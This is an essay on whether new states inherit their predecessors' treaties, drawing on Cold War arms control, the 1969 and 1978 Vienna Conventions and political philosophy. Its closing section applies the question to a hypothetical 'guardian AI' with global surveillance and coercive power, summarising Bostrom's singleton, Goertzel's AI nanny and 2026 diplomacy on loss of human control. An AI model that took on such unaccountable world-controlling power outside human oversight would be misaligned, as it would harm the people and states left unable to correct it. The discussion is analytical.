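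The United States did not rely on the argument that the ABM Treaty had ended in 1991. According to *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (2001), a note from the American Society of International Law, President George W. Bush seemed at first to be preparing to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. Instead, he used the treaty's withdrawal clause, which required six months' notice. He announced the decision on 13 December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. It sent notice to all four states named in the memorandum, which it would not have needed to do if it had been certain that the treaty was no longer in force.

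The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles caused much less trouble. The two sides had already destroyed the missiles it banned, so mainly inspection remained. Ukraine and Belarus took part through agreements in the treaty's commission, and the Senate did not ask to review them. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

### Why did the three states disarm?

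Budjeryn gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty more credit than most accounts do. The best evidence for its influence is what happened to the Soviet Union's conventional weapons. Nobody disputed that the new states could inherit tanks and aircraft, and in May 1992 eight of them divided up the Soviet quotas under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. These states had emerged from the same breakup, but a nearly universal treaty allowed only five powers to have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let Russia and the United States present their demands as a common standard.

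The treaty alone did not disarm the three states, though, because they had not joined it. Refusing to disarm would have put recognition, oil investment and possible loans at risk. American pressure also had an unintended effect, because leaders in the region noticed that visiting officials asked about warheads first, and some concluded that the weapons were the best way to keep Western attention. They remarked that the West would not have let a nuclear-armed Yugoslavia descend into chaos.

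Physical control probably mattered most. Because Moscow controlled the launch system, Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to give up, which made payment and assurances easier to accept. But Ukraine governed the land around the silos, so nobody could safely inspect or remove the missiles without its help. START's membership reflects the importance of territory, since the only former republics to join the treaty were the four with strategic weapons on their soil.

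A guardian agreement could face the same difficulty if a province that housed some of the guardian AI's computers became independent. The new state might be unable to operate the AI, but the other members would still need that state's cooperation to inspect or move the computers.

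## Can a treaty bind states that do not yet exist?

The Lisbon Protocol repaired START after one of its two signatories had disappeared. Negotiators could try to avoid such repairs by adding a clause to a treaty that makes any state that later replaces a member a party too, but a future state is usually free to ignore such a clause.

### Clauses about future states

Under Article 10 of the United Nations' 1978 Convention, if a treaty gives a successor state the option of joining, the state can do so by giving notice. If a treaty declares that the successor "shall be considered as a party", that clause takes effect only if the successor expressly accepts in writing. In both cases, a state that accepts normally counts as a party from the date of the succession.

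A declaration that successor states are bound therefore only gives them the option of joining. Some governments asked whether written acceptance was necessary, and in 1974 the International Law Commission considered a more flexible rule. The Commission kept the requirement because it did not want a new state to acquire obligations "by the will of the original parties". It made no exception for territories whose representatives had been consulted about joining after independence.

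The Commission knew of only a few treaties with clauses like these. The table shows how new states responded to them.

| Treaty | What the clause provided | What new states did |
|---|---|---|
| Tin agreement, 1960 | A territory that took part separately would be "deemed" a party on independence. | None used the clause. Congo and Nigeria signed and ratified in the ordinary way. |
| Coffee agreement, 1962 | A new state could become a party by giving notice within 90 days of independence. | Barbados gave notice that it did not want to join. Kenya missed the deadline and joined three years after independence. |
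| Sugar agreement, 1968 | Much the same option as in the coffee agreement. | Fiji joined, with a notice dated the day it became independent. |
| Agreement on the frontier between Venezuela and British Guiana, 1966 | Guyana would become a party on independence. | Guyana and Venezuela both treated Guyana as a party. |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), as amended in 1955 | A territory that gained control of its own trade relations would be "deemed" a party if the state responsible for it sponsored it. | By 1974 five new states had joined directly, and about 25 after a period of provisional application. |

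Even Belgium did not rely on the tin agreement's clause. It signed for itself and for Ruanda-Urundi, but ratified for Belgium alone so that Rwanda and Burundi could decide for themselves. The next tin agreement, in 1965, repeated the clause, and apparently no new state used it then either.

GATT's clause was also worded to apply automatically, but it was far more successful. Its drafters seem to have had in mind a few self-governing territories, such as Burma and Ceylon, rather than the many new states that later used it. A procedure the members added afterwards probably helped most. It let a new state apply the agreement provisionally, and so keep its trading terms, while it decided whether to join. Guyana's case was different because its colonial legislature had approved the frontier agreement before independence. These are only five treaties, but they suggest that such clauses work when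 the new state already wants the treaty and do little otherwise.

Article 10 does not displace the rest of the 1978 Convention. Article 34 automatically keeps treaties in force for a breakaway state, and the Commission noted that a clause to the same effect would not give that state a right to refuse. Under the Convention, then, a former colony can decline the treaty whatever the clause says, while a breakaway state is bound with or without it. But treaty drafters cannot count on Article 34, because it is doubtful that it is customary law.

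### Treaties that create organisations

A treaty that creates an international organisation is called its constituent instrument. Under Article 4 of the 1978 Convention, the rules of succession apply to such a treaty, but the organisation's own rules, including those on membership, take precedence. In most organisations, a new state therefore has to apply for membership.

The leading case is Pakistan. India was already a member of the United Nations when British India was divided in 1947. The UN Secretariat advised the Security Council that India's membership continued and that Pakistan was a new state that had separated from it. The Council recommended admitting Pakistan as a new member, and the General Assembly agreed after some debate. The Assembly's legal committee then concluded that, as a general rule, a new state cannot claim membership until the UN has formally admitted it, even if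 its land and people previously belonged to a member. Otherwise, a member could have gained extra votes by splitting up.

Some organisations apply this rule even where admission is a formality. Any UN member can join the World Health Organization by accepting its constitution, but a new state cannot join by notification of succession. Looser associations have been less strict. Switzerland, the depositary for the international unions that protect copyright and industrial property, accepted such notifications because these unions had no formal admission process.

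Applying for membership takes time, so most new states were formally outside the postal and telecommunication unions for a while after independence. In practice, both unions treated them as if they had never left. The World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, let former associate members keep their associate rights and duties while they waited for full membership. An organisation can therefore prevent a gap in coverage if the new state wants to join.

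The International Labour Organization preserved its old labour conventions by having new members declare, on admission, that the conventions still bound them. It treated this declaration as a notification of succession, so even a state that joined late was bound from the date of its independence. Indonesia at first promised only to consider ratifying them, but later accepted that its predecessor's ratifications still bound it. By 1974 the practice was so regular that, according to the International Law Commission, some thought it "inconceivable" that a new state would join without making the declaration. The Commission considered adding a provision to help the organisation, but left the matter to the organisation's own rules.

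This is the most successful method on record, but it does not bind any state in advance. New states wanted membership, and the organisation asked for their consent in return. The method would fail with a state that did not care about membership. States can also withdraw from labour conventions later, which made the declaration easier to sign.

### Rights and duties for outsiders

Article 10 follows the general law on states outside a treaty. In LegaCarta's text of the 1969 Convention, Article 34 provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for such a state without its consent. (Article 34 of the 1978 Convention, on breakaway states, is a separate provision.) Under Article 35 of the 1969 Convention, an outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intended this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, however, its consent to a right is presumed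 unless it indicates otherwise.

A treaty can therefore give future states benefits much more easily than burdens. It can also attach conditions to a benefit, and a state that uses the benefit must comply with them. For example, a treaty could offer every future state free vaccines on condition that it let health inspectors in. A state that refused the inspectors would lose the vaccines but would not break the treaty. Under Article 37, the parties can even grant an outside state a right that they cannot later revoke without its consent.

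Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still become binding on states outside the treaty as customary law, but the states that made the treaty cannot make this happen by themselves.

### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

A state bound by a treaty, whether by inheritance or by its own consent, may be able to leave it. Article 54 of the 1969 Convention allows withdrawal under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

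Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes this article as an uneasy compromise. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who led the drafting in 1957, presumed that states could not leave a treaty, with exceptions for types such as alliances and trade agreements. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, rejected a general presumption and proposed two lists in 1963. States would be free to leave alliances, trade agreements, treaties on technical cooperation and treaties that set up international organisations. They would not be free to leave treaties on boundaries, peace, disarmament or the general rules of international law. The Commission could not agree on the lists, and the final article refers only to what the parties intended and to the treaty's "nature".

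Waldock's lists might not settle whether states could leave a guardian agreement that had no exit clause. The agreement would probably create an organisation, which would put it on his list of treaties that states can leave. But it might also ban dangerous weapons and aim to keep the peace, which would put it on his list of treaties that they can't leave.

States have tested the rule several times. In 1971 Senegal gave notice that it was leaving two conventions on the law of the sea, which it said favoured rich countries' fishing fleets. Britain objected that a state could not leave them unilaterally. In the 1950s Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, though neither organisation's treaty provided for withdrawal. Helfer (2005) found in *Exiting Treaties* that these states rejoined within a few years. They accepted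 the organisations' position that they had only paused their participation, and often paid part of the dues they had missed.

Some jurists think this shows that leaving was unlawful, but it shows at least as clearly that nobody could make these states stay. UNESCO later amended its constitution to allow withdrawal. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas write that they know of no organisation that has refused to let a member leave, even where its treaty did not mention withdrawal.

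### Changed circumstances and force

A state might argue instead that the world has changed too much for the treaty to bind it. This is very difficult under Article 62 of the 1969 Convention, which allows the argument only if the change was unforeseen, removes an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transforms their remaining duties. A revolution rarely has both of these effects. A state also cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty, and it can lose the right to make the argument if it continues to accept the treaty after learning of the change.

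Hungary tried this argument at the International Court of Justice in the Danube dams case, citing the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. The court rejected all three grounds in 1997. It found that the political system had mattered when the treaty was made, but that the treaty's purposes of energy, flood control and navigation did not depend on communism. The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform the parties' duties. Advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had clauses that let the parties take them into account. The court inferred from the article's negative wording that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

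If the collapse of an entire political and economic system did not justify leaving a treaty, very little will. The ruling also suggests that a clause about future states can be useful even though it cannot bind a successor. It shows that the parties foresaw a breakup, so it would be harder for one of them to cite the breakup as a reason to leave.

A treaty is void under Article 52 if a state signed it under an unlawful threat or use of force, and this objection does not expire in the same way. Under Article 45, a state that goes along with a treaty can lose the right to object on grounds of error, fraud or changed circumstances, but not on grounds of force. A successor state could therefore argue that its predecessor signed under threat of invasion, even if the predecessor then obeyed the treaty for fifty years. Article 14 of the 1978 Convention leaves that argument open.

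No wording can guarantee that a treaty will last. Under Article 64 of the 1969 Convention, a treaty becomes void if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm. The parties can also end any treaty by unanimous consent, so the governments that conclude it cannot stop later governments from agreeing to abolish it.

### Attempts at permanence

The United Nations Charter has no end date and no withdrawal clause, and some scholars consider the organisation perpetual. In 1945, however, its founders approved a statement that the UN would not force a member to stay if the member felt that exceptional circumstances required it to leave. Indonesia left in 1965, in a dispute over Malaysia's seat on the Security Council, and returned the next year. The UN treated the absence as a pause in its membership, as UNESCO had done.

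Article 2(6) of the Charter also concerns states outside the UN, which would include a new state not yet admitted. It requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the UN's principles as far as peace and security require. But the article places the duty on the UN, not on the non-member, so it is not a clear exception to the rule that a treaty does not bind states without their consent. Switzerland, which joined only in 2002, refused in the 1960s to treat UN sanctions against Rhodesia as legally binding, though it restricted trade with the country anyway. Non-members must still obey the Charter's ban on aggression because the ban is also customary law.

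The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years. It provided that a conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. The treaty could therefore bind a state to a later decision that it opposed, but only because the state had agreed to the procedure when it joined.

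An indefinite treaty can still allow its members to leave. Any party can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Helfer notes that clauses of this kind generally let the departing state judge for itself whether such events have occurred. North Korea used the clause to announce its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The treaty is permanent in that it no longer needs renewal, but each member's commitment is much weaker.

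Few treaties forbid unilateral withdrawal outright. Helfer's example is the 1934 treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which continues the lease until both governments agree to change or end it, unless the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has objected to the base since soon after the 1959 revolution. The lease has lasted, but the United States also occupies the land, so it is hard to say how much the treaty has contributed to that.

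Delaying withdrawal is much more common than forbidding it. A state that gives notice during a war that it is leaving the Geneva Conventions stays bound until peace has been made and the people the Conventions protect have been released and sent home. Many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. Such clauses stop a government from evading a treaty's prohibitions by withdrawing just before it acts.

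Few treaties ban withdrawal completely, and Helfer's comparison of an exit clause to insurance helps explain why. A government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly can risk promising more at the start. A ban on leaving keeps out governments that are not serious, but it may also discourage cautious governments that would have kept their promises. That is a serious drawback for a treaty that needs nearly every state to join.

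### How often do states leave?

O'Connell guessed that about 95 percent of treaties allowed withdrawal, which looks too high for treaties in general. One survey found a similar figure, nearly 90 percent, for treaties registered between 1967 and 1971. But Helfer cites a 2010 study of 142 randomly chosen treaties, mostly bilateral, in which only 60 percent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements in that study had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did, so a new state is more likely to need Article 56 when it inherits a security treaty.

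States seldom use these clauses. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, but only 572 cases in which a state left while others stayed, or about one for every 130 ratifications. Helfer reports more withdrawals, 1,546 between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements, so more than 96 percent had never lost a member this way.

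The pattern is similar for international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. About half of the states that left came back. Governments carried out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, which suggests that many wanted to negotiate better terms rather than leave. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but only six are formal intergovernmental organisations by the researchers' definition. Still, the United States had never left more than two such organisations in a year.

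A state that leaves a treaty faces a modest penalty. Schmidt compared how other states treated a departing state before and after it left. In the seven years after the departure, the treaty's remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with that state, while states outside the treaty did not react in the same way. A government that believed a treaty threatened its independence would probably accept this penalty.

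The averages may also be misleading for new states. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington dissertation, identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties registered between 1919 and 2019. Withdrawals peaked during decolonisation and at the end of the Cold War, which is also when most new states appeared. A treaty could keep nearly all its members for decades and then lose several at once, just when it needed new states to join.

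## Does a new community owe anything on its predecessor's promises?

A new state can often lawfully refuse its predecessor's treaties, and it can leave many of those it accepts, but doing so might still be morally wrong. The simplest argument for a moral obligation is that people should keep their promises, which applies only if the new community is the same one that made the promise.

### Is it the same city?

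Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, describes cities that refused to honour their contracts after overthrowing a tyrant or an oligarchy. They argued that the tyrant, not the city, had made the contracts, and that a regime based on force did not serve the common good. Aristotle replied that some democracies also begin in violence, so by this argument their acts would not be the city's either.

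Aristotle then asked what makes a city the same city over time. He held that a city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so when the constitution changes, it is for the most part a different city. He compared it to a chorus, since the same performers can make up a tragic chorus and a comic one, and we call these different choruses. He preferred this to comparing a city to a river, which stays the same river while its water flows away, as a city's people die and others are born.

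Aristotle left open whether the new city should keep the old one's commitments, calling that "quite another question" from whether it is still the same city. He was right to separate the two, because a different city might still owe something, as an heir does, and the same city might have a good excuse for not paying.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius compared a people to a river or a living body, which survives the replacement of its parts. According to *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace, a people can remain the same for a thousand years. The Romans were one people under kings, consuls and emperors. A republic that becomes a monarchy still owes its earlier debts, because the same people has the same rights and only exercises them differently. A people ends only if its members die out or it loses its political organization, as happened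 in Capua when Rome let the inhabitants stay but abolished their senate and magistrates.

Grotius and the Swiss jurist Vattel distinguished personal treaties, which a ruler makes for himself and which end with his reign, from real treaties, which attach to the state and outlast him. Vattel thought that naming a king in a treaty did not make it personal, and that a treaty for the king "and his successors" was plainly real. The phrase Hamilton picked out in the French treaties therefore counted against Hamilton's argument. In doubtful cases, Vattel presumed that a treaty was real if it benefited both sides and personal if it mainly burdened one, since a ruler was unlikely to have meant to burden his country for ever.

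These rules work well for a change of government but are much less helpful when a people divides. Grotius's example was the Persian Empire, which Alexander's successors split among themselves. He thought that whatever the old state had held in common should be managed jointly or divided in fair proportions. That is sensible for a treasury or a debt, but an extradition treaty can't be divided into shares. Fair division also doesn't determine whether either part is still the people that signed the treaty.

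### Jefferson's nineteen years

A people may be unable to bind its future members even if it undoubtedly remains the same people. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take its produce without owning it, like a tenant's right to farm land for life. Jefferson reasoned that if a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend several generations' income himself, and the land would belong to the dead. He thought heirs pay their parents' debts only because the law of their society requires it, and that no such law governs successive generations, which are like independent nations to each other.

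The historian Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that much of Jefferson's letter was commonplace at the time. Its arithmetic is more distinctive. Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members were all born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died at 55. At 21 they could take on a debt lasting 34 years, at 22 one lasting 33, and at 54 one lasting only a year.

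Real people are born and die every day, so Jefferson calculated how long it would be before most of the adults who had agreed to a debt were dead. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths, and imagined a society with that many births a year and the same pattern of deaths. It would have a constant population of 617,703, including 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

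Jefferson concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond 19 years. He held that constitutions and laws also expired after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson illustrated the danger with a loan. Suppose that Louis XV's generation borrows money in Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years, and promises 12⅝ percent a year forever after. That is about what a 5 percent loan would require if the unpaid interest compounded for 19 years, so the lenders lose nothing by waiting. The borrowers spend the money on food and drink and leave the interest for their children to pay. Jefferson thought the children would owe nothing.

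Jefferson did not mention treaties, but by the same reasoning the French alliance of 1778 would have lasted until 1797. He could therefore defend it in 1793 without abandoning his theory.

### What happens when generations overlap?

Suppose the adults of Jefferson's imaginary society vote for a treaty. The adult population stays constant, so young people who never voted replace the voters who die. Just before the term ends, nearly 174,000 of the 348,000 adults have never voted on the treaty, but it still binds them. Someone who turned 21 the day after the vote stays bound until about 40, when the treaty lapses. The lapse also frees the roughly 174,000 surviving voters, who made the promise themselves.

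Choosing a different number of years would not fix Jefferson's argument. If newcomers are like an independent nation, the old vote cannot bind them for even a day. If it can bind them because they have joined a continuing society, Jefferson needs another reason for it to stop binding them once the original voters become a minority.

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison observed that if silence never counted as agreement, people coming of age would not be bound by earlier majorities. Society would have to pass every law again unanimously whenever new members joined, or get each of them to accept majority rule expressly. To avoid this, he relied on tacit assent, which one may infer when people do not object.

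Madison also thought that the living owed something for what they had received. The land in its natural state might be nature's gift, but improvements made by the dead were "a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". Borrowing to repel an invader protects people not yet born, and the American debt of 1790 was perhaps mainly for posterity's benefit. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts. Madison proposed that the burdens one generation passes on must not exceed the benefits. He conceded that few of the burdens nations leave behind would pass this test.

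If laws expired automatically, property rights that depended on them would lapse, land would lose value as the date approached, and factions would fight over what came next. Jefferson anticipated the alternative of letting each generation repeal what it dislikes, but he answered that bribery, faction and unequal representation often block repeal even when most people want it. Tremmel, in *Research Highlights*, argues that very rigid constitutions are unjust to later generations, but suggests that commissions could meet at fixed intervals to consider reforms, so that each generation has a say without everything lapsing.

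Madison has the better argument about people who grow up in an existing state, but his appeal to tacit assent is much less useful for binding a new state. The International Law Commission refused to treat a new state's silence as consent to its predecessor's treaties, and a community that has just declared independence has openly objected to being governed by the old state, though not necessarily to every treaty the old state made.

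### Thompson on promises that outlive us

The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson bases these obligations on what people want to happen after their deaths. *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, a God and the Good Life teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, reproduces much of the argument. Most people care about things beyond their lifetimes, such as their children's future, the survival of an ideal or their reputation. Thompson calls these lifetime-transcending interests, and thinks a meaningful life is hard to live without them. So people have good reason to want a practice in which survivors respect certain wishes of the dead.

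Thompson's example is Aunt Mabel, a fundamentalist Christian who wants a church burial with her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who would rather donate the organs and cremate the body without a ceremony. But this relative also has wishes about their own body after death, and thinks it reasonable to ask others to respect them. It would be inconsistent for the relative to rely on the practice of honoring the wishes of the dead while ignoring Aunt Mabel's.

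One might object that some people care about nothing beyond their own lives, such as an art collector who locks paintings away for private enjoyment. Thompson replies that even this collector depends on other people continuing to value art, because hiding the paintings would be pointless if others stopped valuing art.

The argument also applies to treaties. A state that signs a fifty-year treaty is asking citizens not yet born to keep it, and it cannot reasonably do so while ignoring similar promises its predecessors made. Thompson accepts limits on what the dead can demand. For example, parents have no right to require their children to keep the same religion, and people should ask of their successors only what they would accept from their predecessors.

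A community that defines itself by breaking away is a hard test for this view, because it may deny being the old state's heir at all. The argument still partly applies, since nearly every new state signs boundary treaties and issues long-term bonds, and expects later generations to honour them. It therefore accepts that a political community can bind its later members. But this shows only that it should keep the promises it inherits, and it may still dispute whether it inherits its predecessor's.

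Thompson (2020), in *The ethics of intergenerational relationships*, argues that we have obligations to future people "because, and only because, they are our descendants or successors". If obligations to the past depend on a relationship in the same way, a community seems able to escape them by denying the relationship.

A new state should not escape its predecessor's promises just by denying a connection to it, because the connection does not depend on whether the new state acknowledges it. If the people of a breakaway province voted in the old state's elections and their representatives helped ratify the treaty, they were among those who made the promise. Thompson's argument gives little reason to treat the old state's promises as theirs if it ruled them without giving them a say.

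Some breakaway communities have accepted commitments from the past. Kosovo accepted the old Yugoslavia's obligations but ignored Serbia's, in effect choosing which predecessor to succeed. *Traditions of Early American Treaty Inheritance*, a law journal article, examines three periods in which the United States had to decide whether to inherit treaties that had applied to the thirteen colonies. It argues that inheritance became the dominant legal norm, although the International Law Commission used the United States as an example of the clean slate. This would support Thompson's view, since revolutionaries who rejected the king would still have kept his treaties. But the article presents inheritance as a means to stability and security, which a government can want without feeling any duty to the past.

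### What other parties have relied on

If other people have relied on a promise, that can matter even to a new community that didn't make it. Suppose a country closes its vaccine factory because its neighbour has agreed to supply it with vaccines, and then the neighbour's province where those vaccines are made secedes. The new state promised nothing, but it knows that people across the border depend on its factory and will be in danger if deliveries stop suddenly.

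The new state should at least keep supplying the vaccines while the other country rebuilds its own supply, but it is much harder to argue that it must do so for ever. Reliance usually supports notice, a transition period and perhaps compensation. Nyerere offered roughly this when he kept Britain's bilateral treaties in force for two years.

The argument is also partly circular. Relying on a promise is reasonable only if there is reason to expect it to last, and a partner who knows that new states start with a clean slate should allow for that. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its constitution that debts would lapse after 19 years, to put lenders on their guard. Lenders can protect themselves by charging more or lending less, but a country that has already destroyed its weapons in return for a neighbour's promise cannot. Reliance is therefore a stronger reason to honour a predecessor's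 promises in disarmament than in finance.

New communities have their own reasons to care whether their predecessors' promises are kept. In *Should They Honor The Promises of Their Parents' Leaders?*, Gosseries (2007) asks whether the poorest countries must repay what earlier leaders borrowed. Gosseries rejects cancelling a debt simply because the lender's descendants are richer than the borrower's, since lenders would then avoid poor countries, which need credit to develop. Gosseries compares this to a law requiring higher pay for less fortunate workers, which would discourage employers from hiring them. Similarly, a state that might break up will find it hard to get good terms in a treaty if nobody expects its successors to keep it.

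### Taking the territory with its burdens

Gosseries would look instead at how the loan affected the two communities. This is close to Madison's view of debts between generations, and it does not require the borrower and successor to be the same people. A new community takes over ports, schools and power stations along with the land. If it keeps them, it has a reason to bear the costs that came with them.

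Suppose a neighbouring country paid for half of a dam in return for half its electricity, and the province containing the dam then secedes. If the new state keeps the dam and cuts off the supply, it has in effect taken the neighbour's money. Calling itself a new people would be a poor defence. Grotius's rule about dividing common property fairly leads to the same result.

The obligation should not exceed the benefit, so a dam worth a billion dollars can't justify a debt of five billion. The benefit must also have come from someone other than the community itself. Many colonies built their own railways through taxes and forced labour, and the lines often ran from a mine to a port for the ruler's convenience. Such a former colony may be owed more than it owes.

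A new state cannot refuse some of the benefits of its predecessor's treaties. If neighbouring countries disarmed under the old treaty, the new state is safer whether it likes the treaty or not, and it would be unfair to exploit their restraint by building up its own army. Still, a state that chooses to keep a benefit such as a dam has a clearer obligation than one that merely finds itself safer.

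### Can temporary power bind others for ever?

All these obligations are weaker if whoever made the promise had no authority to make it. Jefferson wrote that people who had bought perpetual privileges were like honest buyers of "what the seller had no right to convey". Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle still has to give it back, even though they relied on the seller. Nyerere made this objection to the lease of the port at Dar es Salaam, because Britain's own rights in Tanganyika had been temporary.

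People who hold power temporarily can make commitments that last beyond their term. Otherwise, no elected government's treaties would survive its leaving office. Company directors who serve for one year can sign thirty-year leases, and these don't end at the next annual meeting, because making long commitments is part of the job that the shareholders gave them.

It is more useful to ask what the predecessor's power to make promises was for. A trustee may sell an orphan's field to pay for school, even though the child can never get it back, but may not commit the child to a lifetime of unpaid work, even if the trustee sincerely believes it will be good for the child. The sale serves the child's interests and leaves most later choices open, while the work contract takes those choices away. Vattel reasoned similarly that a treaty which would ruin the nation was void, because no ruler had authority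 to destroy what the nation had entrusted to him.

So a ruler can sometimes bind others for ever, but needs a much better reason than for a commitment they can leave. A permanent ban on genocide is easy to justify, because nobody had a right to commit it. A completed transfer of land is also easier to defend than a continuing duty, because nothing remains to be done. This partly explains why Nyerere could reject a perpetual lease and keep the colonial borders, though the danger of war was a better reason for keeping them. A promise to obey another body's future decisions is the hardest permanent promise to justify, because the people it binds never agreed to it and those who did agree could not know what it would require.

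Bad faith also limits what a successor owes. *Some Promises Ought Not Be Honored*, an essay on odious debt, argues that a population and its descendants may refuse to repay money that a government borrowed in their name and used for private or illegitimate purposes. The essay holds that a huge share of public debt is odious, because governments of all kinds have misused public funds. If so, the argument would release many old states, as well as new ones, from their debts.

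Whether borrowed money served the public interest is hard to prove. Alexander Sack, who set out the doctrine of odious debt in 1927, gave this test little practical weight. Gosseries explains that Sack found it too arbitrary and vague, because a borrower can usually spend the money as it likes and it is hard to match a particular expense to a particular loan. A treaty is easier to judge in this respect because, unless it is secret, anyone can read it and see whom it burdens.

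### Seceding states, former colonies and empty land

The table applies these arguments to three kinds of new community.

| New community | Other parties' reliance | Burdens of the territory | Limits of the old ruler's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seceding state | A strong reason to keep a treaty, at least for a transition period | A fair share of common assets and debts | Little excuse if its people had a real say in the old state |
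| Former colony | A reason to give notice and negotiate | Only for benefits that the colony did not pay for itself | A strong excuse in most cases |
| Community on empty land | Applies to founders who leave a scheme that others still rely on | Almost none, except for what the founders took with them | An excuse only for founders who had no say in the old state |

The difference between a seceding state and a former colony matters less here than in the 1978 Convention, because the moral answer depends on how the old ruler governed the people. The legal category is only a rough guide to that.

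A new community might also settle empty land, where nobody ever lived under the old treaties. Grotius came nearest to discussing this case when he wrote about the colonies that Greek cities sent overseas, which, unlike the colonies of modern empires, were not dependent territories. He thought such settlers formed a new people with its own rights, though he agreed with Thucydides that they still owed their mother city respect and obedience. But a people that emigrates as a whole and keeps its political form remains the same people. On this view, an island nation that moved to escape the rising sea would still be bound by its promises, but a few hundred people who left their countries to settle an uninhabited island would form a new people.

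The settlers themselves would still be partly bound by their old states' promises. Suppose every state has banned research on a dangerous virus, and a group of scientists moves to the island to continue it. Other countries gave up the research because everyone else did. The ban protected the scientists too, and many of them probably had a vote in the states that agreed to it. These facts give them obligations that moving to the island doesn't cancel.

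Their grandchildren would be in a different position, because they would have promised nothing and left nothing. They would still have the duty every community has not to put the rest of humanity in grave danger. That duty makes reckless work on the virus wrong, whether or not anyone ever signed a treaty. It would not by itself require them to admit the treaty's inspectors if they could show in some other way that their work was safe.

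## Would new states be bound by an agreement that set up a guardian AI?

A guardian agreement would require the people of a new state to accept the orders of a machine that other people had put in charge before they were born, which is a much greater demand than giving inspectors access.

### Where the idea comes from

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine would all count. Such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life.

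Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could end arms races and other contests that separate states may be unable to stop. The main argument against is that if it went bad, so would the whole civilisation. People can flee a failing state or copy a better one, but a singleton would leave no outside society to flee to or copy. Bostrom also thought a singleton might last for ever.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed something closer to a guardian AI. The system would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build far more powerful AI safely, and it would have to hand over control within 200 years. It would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority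 of humans would oppose. This inhibition protects humanity as a whole but does little for a new state of two million people who disagree with everyone else.

Critics told Goertzel that setting up a guardian AI would require a world government, and he replied that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install the AI without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. A guardian agreement would be the second route.

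*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers an AI nanny that would hold back superhuman AI forever rather than for a limited time. Others doubt that a nanny is a useful halfway step. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making one safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully friendly AI.

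Succession matters a great deal even over 200 years. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, and most of the members that joined later were not independent when the founders signed its Charter.

### Where talks stand in December 2026

No guardian agreement exists, though governments talk about AI more than they used to. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

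The United States and China have made narrower arrangements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two would begin a formal dialogue by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

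After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A guardian AI with the power to use force on its own judgment would break that understanding.

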